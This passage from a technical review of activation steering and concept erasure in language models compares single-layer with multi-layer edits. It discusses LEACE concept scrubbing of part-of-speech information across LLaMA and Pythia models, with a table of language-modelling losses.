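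A better comparison would tune the strength of each edit separately, compare their effects at the same loss of fluency, and limit both methods to the same number of trials. A 32-layer model has 32 single layers but 4,960 sets of three. With five possible strengths at each layer, there are 160 settings for one-layer edits and 620,000 for three-layer edits. The best three-layer setting will tend to look better by luck, so the comparison also needs test questions that weren't used to choose the settings. W2S-Multi meets this last condition because it predicts the layers without seeing the test answers. PIVOT has a related imbalance, because training 12 vectors adjusts 12 times as many numbers as training one.

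The comparisons described earlier don't show whether editing several layers works better than editing one. Extra layers added little to the trained mathematics vectors, helped some of TopoSteer's edits and weakened Gadgil and colleagues' tailored vectors on two-option questions.

### Erasing a concept from every layer

The case for editing several layers is strongest when the aim is to remove a concept entirely, because the network may be able to rebuild the concept from anything that remains, as BERT did with the parts of speech of visible words. *LEACE* addresses this with *concept scrubbing*, which erases the concept from the input to every transformer block.

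Concept scrubbing fits an eraser to the hidden states at the first layer, applies it, and passes the edited states to the next layer before fitting another. This order matters when a later layer recalculates the erased concept. Suppose layer 6 normally represents part of speech along one direction, but after an erasure at layer 5 it recalculates the part of speech and represents it along another. An eraser fitted to layer 6 of the unedited model would remove the first direction and miss the second.

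INLP deletes so many directions that applying it at several layers makes a model produce gibberish. *LEACE* compares its own eraser with SAL, which also guarantees that no linear classifier can find the concept but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The table shows how removing part-of-speech information from every layer affects the model's predictions, measured in bits per byte of text. Lower values mean better predictions.

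| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
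| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column is for a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency, ignoring context. Removing as many random directions as LEACE removes did almost no harm. *LEACE* takes the results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

The Pythia results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the frequency baseline, which uses no information about parts of speech in the context. Losing that information alone shouldn't make a model worse than the baseline. Some of the loss in performance probably occurs because blocks receive inputs unlike any in training, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

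The random control may not detect this kind of damage. It removes the same number of directions, but directions that separate nouns from verbs probably carry more of the variation in hidden states than random ones do, so removing them would be a larger edit. The experiment also didn't test single-layer erasure in the same models, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from repeating the erasure at every layer. The single-layer erasures in BERT aren't a substitute, because BERT is a different kind of model with a different prediction task.

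Scrubbing also takes more resources than a single erasure. Fitting the erasers in order required up to 500 GB of storage for hidden states. Recomputing the states as needed avoids this storage but makes the computation grow with the square of the number of layers.

### When one layer is preferable

Editing one layer is better for finding out where a network uses a concept. If editing every layer changes the output, the concept probably matters somewhere, but the experiment doesn't show where. The result is even harder to interpret if the edits include the last layers, where an edit can directly raise the logits of a few words.

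One layer is also preferable when the same edit has to work on many different inputs and a sweep has already found a layer where a modest edit strength works. In Nelwan and Wicaksono's tests, going from one fixed layer to three corrected 83 more answers and made 84 more wrong.

An edit that fades may not need repeating if later layers have already acted on the new value, as they did after early edits in the Othello variant where trapped discs disappear.

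Reading the concept again after a single edit can help to decide whether to add more. Three results call for different responses:

- The concept survives, but the output doesn't change. More edits along the same directions probably won't help, because the network may not be using those directions or may already have drawn its conclusions. A different direction or an earlier layer is a better next step.
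- The concept fades before the layers that use it. A reset at the layer where it fades would restore what was lost without the overshoot of a second full addition.
- The concept fades, but the output changes as intended. One edit is enough.

Resets look like the safest way to edit several layers when the probes are good, but the evidence for them comes mainly from Othello-GPT. PIVOT and the study by Nelwan and Wicaksono both used additive edits, so neither tested resets.
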